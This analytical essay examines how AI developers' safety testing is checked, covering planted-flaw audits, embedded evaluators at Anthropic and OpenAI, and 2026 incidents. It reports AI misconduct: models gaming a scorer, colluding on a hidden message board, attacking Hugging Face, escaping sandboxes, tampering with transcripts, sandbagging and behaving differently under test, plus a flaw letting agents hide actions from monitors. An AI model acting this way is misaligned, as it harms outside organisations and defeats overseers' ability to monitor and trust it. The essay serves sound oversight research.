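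Four teams, which did not know the secret goal, then had up to three days to investigate the model. Three of them could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with prompts, and using software that identifies concepts in the model's internal activity.

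This result suggests that access matters a great deal, and outside evaluators usually get less of it than a developer's own staff. But only one team had restricted access, and it might have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also tested only one flaw, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate for any team.

Tests with planted flaws may also overstate how well a red team does in routine work, for two reasons. A flaw that researchers have trained into a model on purpose may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident, which would make it easier to detect. Testers who know there is something to find may also search harder than they usually would. A company could reduce the second problem by planting flaws in only some models and not telling the red team which. It would then also learn how often the team raises false alarms.

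### Comparing companies with each other and with governments

A developer can also check its red team's work by having another organisation test the same model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, in what OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. A developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on its own tests, so a competitor's tests are fairer. The competitor also has a reason to find faults, though it may not want to publish a method that would expose weaknesses in its own models.

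Government institutes have found weaknesses that companies missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent after its release and found two security flaws that OpenAI's pre-release testing had not removed. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack on the model could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

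The UK's AI Security Institute compares models by how long experts need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they examined. The time they needed rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Expert hours are in some ways more informative than an attack success rate, because they account for attackers who adapt and give some idea of how much effort an attack would take. But they depend on the experts' skill, and a new technique could cut seven hours to minutes.

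These comparisons show that a clean result from a company is weak evidence about what a skilled outsider would find. They do not provide an average error rate for company red teams, because government testers chose which systems to examine and published selected results, and neither side has released the full list of findings that the two-team estimate requires.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same in a test as it would with real users, which is doubtful because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that the model thought it was in a test and had let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts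 from an automated audit, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The effect might be modest. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and that recognising the test prevented any misbehaviour in 430 of them. The rate in the other 570 would be 1.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, which managers could allow for. Recognition that Anthropic's tools fail to detect would be more serious, because nobody could correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own assessment.

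A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's report considers whether models "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve their chances of release or to reduce monitoring. A red team that gets a poor answer about growing a virus would then have to work out whether the model was unable to help or was deliberately underperforming. Removing the model's safeguards, as OpenAI did for its biology experts, deals with open refusals but not necessarily with deliberately bad answers.

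OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because one might expect models to behave better when they know someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model believes the test is measuring. For instance, a model might ignore a warning because it assumes the tester wants to see it finish the task. The tests were still useful for ranking models, since those that scored better also tended to do better in real use.

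OpenAI tries to make its tests harder to recognise by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having a new model continue them. When the model needs to use a tool, another model simulates the tool's response, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI expects newer models to notice mistakes that older ones missed, so the same test may be less realistic for later models.

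### From the test to real use

Even a model that never recognised a test could behave differently in situations nobody had tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and then to groups of agents, because each step adds sources of variation.

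Tests can exaggerate danger as well as miss it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that tests of help with biological weapons arguably leave out important physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of laboratory work. A model might answer every question correctly and still not enable an amateur to produce anything. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting its ASL-3 precautions, because the tests showed that the danger was at least plausible.

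Anthropic made several of these criticisms itself in *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). The company concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on this measure but would fail to help people who needed it. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. In cybersecurity, for example, a model should refuse to carry out an attack but still explain how to defend against one.

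The paper also criticises tests that consist of a single message. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the paper's example of a user who plans a romance scam while pretending to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, and the intention becomes clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and adapt to the answers of the model being tested. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This is stricter than an average over messages, because a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of failing at each message will fail about 18 per cent of ten-message conversations.

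Scoring has other problems. Test questions may have leaked into a model's training data, which can raise its score without making it any safer. AI judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, and they may rate a dangerous answer as safe because it contains a warning. Ryan adds in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to check AI judges against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results.

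These recommendations are sensible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the weaknesses of its own methods. But the recommendations aren't binding, and Anthropic can decide how far its own system cards follow them. Outsiders could check whether a safety claim in its next system card comes with the number of attempts, the judge's error rate and the results for harmless requests.

### The records an auditor would need

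Companies must start keeping most of the necessary records before a test begins. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. An auditor who wanted to measure a red team's performance would need:

- the exact version of the model, with its safeguards and settings;
- the team's charter, its members' expertise, and the time, money and access they had;
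- every attempt, including the failures, with the full prompts and answers, so that the auditor can calculate success rates per attempt and per goal;
- the rule for judging success, with its date, and the judge's error rate for each model;
- separate lists of findings from each team, made before the teams compared notes;
- the planted flaws, if there were any, and which ones the team found;
- any evidence that the model recognised the test;
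- a list of all the tests that the company planned, ran or abandoned;
- the fixes for each finding and the results of retesting.

The list of abandoned tests is easy to overlook. If a model has a 47 per cent chance of getting a perfect score on a short test by luck, a company that runs five such tests, each with fresh prompts, has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one perfect score. The company could truthfully publish that score alone, and readers would learn the other results only from a record of all five tests.

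An auditor also needs the company's reasoning. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is not too dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. If testers fail to break a biological safeguard in 300 attempts, one assumption might be that real attackers will be no more persistent. If the company writes that down, an auditor can compare those 300 attempts with the number a determined attacker could make in a weekend.

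## Outside evaluators working on the company's terms

An outsider can check a company's safety claims only with information that the company holds. Most academics have access only to the public chatbot. A specialist firm may receive an unreleased model for a few weeks. Six people from METR have had office space and company laptops at Anthropic since October 2026. METR is a Californian non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. Outsiders with more access can check more, but they depend more on the company's permission.

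### Researchers nobody invited

Anyone with an account can attack a chatbot and publish the results. The developer did not choose these researchers and cannot edit their papers, but it can close their accounts. Its terms of service usually prohibit trying to bypass the safeguards, and a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will give advice on fraud sends much the same messages as a fraudster.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that fear of a ban or a lawsuit discourages some people from testing models or publishing what they find. They asked companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows accepted rules for reporting flaws. The technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account, for example by letting a university or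 another independent body vouch for the work, or by offering a proper appeal against suspension. Neither commitment would bind a public prosecutor or a person whose data leaked during the test.

When the proposal came out, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection to people who reported security flaws. But Anthropic and Meta kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their protection depended on the goodwill of the company the research might embarrass.

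A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting system modelled on the one for software bugs. Researchers would use a standard report form. Companies would accept reports about many kinds of harm, not only security flaws, and would protect the people who sent them. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every developer whose products might share the flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so telling only one company may leave the other's users exposed.

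Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic offers outsiders bounties for jailbreaking its biological weapons classifiers, which its ordinary rules forbid. But a researcher who wants to know how readily the same model helps with fraud may have no such permission. Legal protection also wouldn't give these researchers access to an unreleased model or the company's internal test results.

### Contractors and government institutes

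Companies give selected outsiders early versions of a model and permission to attack it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside bodies it had worked with, and said it had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in areas such as deception, offensive cybersecurity and planning laboratory work.

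A paid contractor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be tactful. Unpaid testers can have too little access to reach a firm conclusion. The Alignment Research Center, which then included METR, tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the centre's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model's dangerous capabilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training). METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, for which the companies supplied computing credits but made no formal commitment to continued access.

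Government institutes don't need a developer's fees. The US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the institute's first test with its British counterpart, which examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90 per cent of one group of cybersecurity tasks below expert level and 36 per cent of a harder, apprentice-level group. It was worse than human experts at biological research questions, though it sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. Jailbreaks also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. But the agreements were voluntary, so the institutes could test only what the companies chose to give them.

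Two outsiders got a much closer look in a trial at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who examined the company's system for monitoring its AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and did not let its devices leave the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

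OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Readers could learn from the summary that the monitoring had serious gaps, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything important, because the company could redact sensitive information and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose any redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

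### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to study the private material and publish evidence and conclusions.

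The METR team has roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The last exclusion could matter a good deal, because if a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR would have to work this out from the model's behaviour or from what staff told it.

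Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only on narrowly defined grounds, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists customer data, legal privilege and model architecture among those grounds. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

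METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator a reason not to annoy the company early on.

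METR's first major report on Anthropic after the announcement shows how redaction can work, although it came from an earlier project. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also used informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average.

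In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The report discloses the extent of the redactions at the top and includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

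Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might have shown rivals how to go faster, which would have increased the danger METR was studying. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify redacting almost any good evidence about why Anthropic's research was accelerating. The public could not see most of the grounds for METR's judgement on the main question, so it had to trust that judgement.

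Still, METR was free to disagree with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If METR had needed Anthropic's approval to publish, the company could have kept that disagreement from being published.

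### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate task for each. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. It also plans to retest the company's monitoring. Transluce is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire is examining what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of its findings.

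OpenAI's agreement with Apollo puts six people inside the company for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the terms at length.

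OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others.

Apollo also cannot freely publish what it learns in conversation. If an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from computer logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also means that Apollo may need OpenAI's help to prove a claim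 that embarrasses OpenAI.

OpenAI can ask for redactions too, including of the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo will publish two reports, including their methods, their limitations and any questions it could not assess. In September, before signing the agreements, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, in which it asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication could help an attacker.

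The table compares the two best-described arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Internal systems | Roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three exclusions | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the four claims |
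| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but needs confirmation or independent proof of what employees tell it |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined grounds, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

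### Altman's promise

After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would follow with "employee-like access". Several safety researchers think the November programme breaks this promise.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues in the NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, that talking to staff helps evaluators discover what they have overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well lead a worried engineer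 to keep quiet.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI also conceded in a footnote to the announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote in its proposal that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

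OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. ITPro also quotes the company's view that the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

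The programme may well satisfy the accord, but it does not give the assessors what Altman promised. Ordinary employees can ask a colleague about a problem without first getting that colleague approved, and they can usually follow discussions outside their own project. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, though he welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen good partners. Narrow access can still produce important results, because METR can set its own priorities within the training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, which is far more than an outsider could do with the finished model.

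### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators were already publicly disputed. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an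 accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him calling the dismissals "pretextual".

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three fired researchers had published, in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company does not dismiss people for that. They did not describe the breach, saying they generally keep employment matters private. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported Balesni's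 claim that the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employer may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former staff, and employees may not know everything an investigation found. OpenAI could also be staying silent to hide a weak case.

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI agreed with all three recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz highlighted a more practical request, that the company state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without such rules, a cautious employee may tell an evaluator only what is already in the documents. OpenAI's list of approved employees could reduce uncertainty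 for those on it, but it also lets the company choose whom evaluators hear from.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September, before either company had announced its terms. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for independent evaluators, a range of organisations and viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms, but they also know from experience which restrictions hinder evaluations.

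Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to the access the Forum would give evaluators. The Forum would exclude sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and Anthropic also withholds its model architecture from METR. OpenAI falls much further short because it limits each organisation to a particular task and, for Apollo, selects the staff. But OpenAI uses a wider range of evaluators, with four organisations embedded at once. Anthropic has given full access only to METR, so a mistake or blind spot there could go unnoticed.

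The Forum would let companies redact information to protect critical interests in intellectual property, privacy, security or public safety, and would put a time limit on the redaction process. Even under these rules, Anthropic could defend its heavy redactions in November, since it claimed both commercial and safety reasons for them. The letter does not explain who would decide whether an interest was critical. METR's and Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not mention them.

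The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board promptly and without managers filtering what they say. This would give directors a source of information besides senior managers, which is also what Schuett wanted from internal audit. METR's proposals, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, included private interviews with staff and timely publication. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure, which suggests that it too considers the present terms incomplete.

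Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition for a voluntary programme to meet, because a company can punish an evaluator for a bad report without suing it, by ending the arrangement and inviting someone else.

### Money and independence

Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture is hard to reconcile with a strict version of that rule. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing for Anthropic. But in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A report that Claude was unsafe could damage Accenture's sales.

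Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it may not be dependent in the ordinary sense. The Forum's stricter test, that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, fits the problem better, and Accenture would fail it. Faculty's engineers might still find real flaws, and Anthropic could use their results internally, but the public would have less reason to trust a favourable report.

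METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it does accept model access and free tokens from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Tokens are the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR used them mostly for data analysis. The free tokens are worth money because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. Its access to unreleased models is probably worth more, because METR can't get it from another supplier.

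METR also has an older, indirect connection to Anthropic. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Evaluators should disclose connections like this, especially in a field where many people know one another. The connection is no evidence that anyone influenced METR's work, and METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in November counts against the idea.

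According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's task looked a lot like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make models safer, but it is a weak substitute for a public assessment. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which could stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the companies they have assessed. Later proposals for independent funding would address payments but not a company's power to choose its evaluators.

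### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team can cover much of Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reviews, incident reports and test results.

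An earlier METR study of research speed took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Six people could do roughly ten studies of that size in a year if they did nothing else. In that time, Anthropic would probably release several models and train others that it never released. METR can use AI to read faster, but this has drawbacks. Mother Jones notes that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, gave much of its analysis to AI agents, and warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

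A small team can still learn a lot by choosing at random what to check. Suppose a company makes 100 safety decisions in a year and handles 20 of them badly. Evaluators who examine ten at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 20. If the company handles only one decision badly, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Six people with wide access could therefore discover that a company was generally careless, but they could easily miss a single mistake that could lead to a catastrophe. If the company chose the ten decisions, they might miss the general carelessness as well.

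## Who answers when a test harms outsiders

A security red team needs permission from the owner of the systems it attacks, because breaking into a computer without permission is usually a crime. Before work starts, the two sides normally agree on a document called the rules of engagement, which lists the systems the team may attack, the methods it may use, whom to call if something goes wrong and when the team must stop. Suppose a bank hires a team to attack its network, and the team discovers that another company runs the bank's payroll. The bank cannot give permission to attack that company, so the team has to stop there and ask.

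Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the host, which owns the target, and the red team. The host sets the scope, gives legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish flaws after a grace period. The testers stay within that scope and report what they find. The two sides must also agree on who warns other companies that may have the same flaw. AI red teams often have no such explicit arrangements. For example, OpenAI fixed the flaw that exposed ChatGPT's training data, but Google later released models that had it too.

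This list of duties leaves out emergency contacts and a duty to stop. It also covers only two parties and assumes that the attackers will keep to an agreement. When a company measures how well a model can hack, the model is the attacker and the company is both host and tester. If the model gets out of the test environment, it may attack people who never agreed to the test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

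In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products to see the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack.

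The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on other companies' services.

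The test contributed to the attack. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July, and some were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the exercises discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some of the agents that recognised the attack was outside their task refused to take part, but others carried on.

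Hugging Face learned who had attacked it nine days after the agents first reached its production servers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advises that they need not stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
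| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them with the attack and inform Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

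Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not know about the message board in early July, or did not understand its significance. That is plausible, but it is also a good reason for a fixed duty to stop. On 27 June the on-call team had to judge how serious the agents' behaviour was, and misjudged it. If any test had to stop once it left its agreed scope, the team would only have had to notice that the agents had left it.

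OpenAI had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

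California alleges that another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, during a training run. According to IBTimes UK's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, since OpenAI reserves it for the most severe alerts. If it didn't apply, OpenAI probably defines those alerts too narrowly, because the rule should cover escapes.

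### Anthropic's three cases and the contractor Irregular

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests behind the three break-ins went back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic found the break-ins only in late July, so the earliest may have gone unexplained for about three months. The company later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

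Meta and Google had cases involving Irregular, a contractor. According to Dubach, OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. When a contractor takes part in a test, each side can assume that the other is watching the agents. The rules of engagement therefore need to name the person who watches the agents and the person who can switch them off.

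METR has recorded 44 cases in which major developers' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of these cases may have harmed nobody outside the company, but they suggest the July attack was not a freak event.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

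OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood expected to spend two days at the company. After they questioned how OpenAI had selected the data, it invited them back twice, for two days each time. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300, which they believe covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The extra visits also allowed them to correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they had thought an important agent's name referred to a phase of the agents' project.

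The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the model that had led the attack. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to that model. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators needed AI agents because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The agents did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. The agents made errors that nobody noticed for some time, and METR expects that others remain. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. A human investigator with a comparable connection to the suspects would normally have to step aside, though the connection doesn't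 mean the agents covered anything up.

The attacking agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had disguised. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and any concealment or collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the company's response. It therefore describes in detail what the agents did but does not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them sooner.

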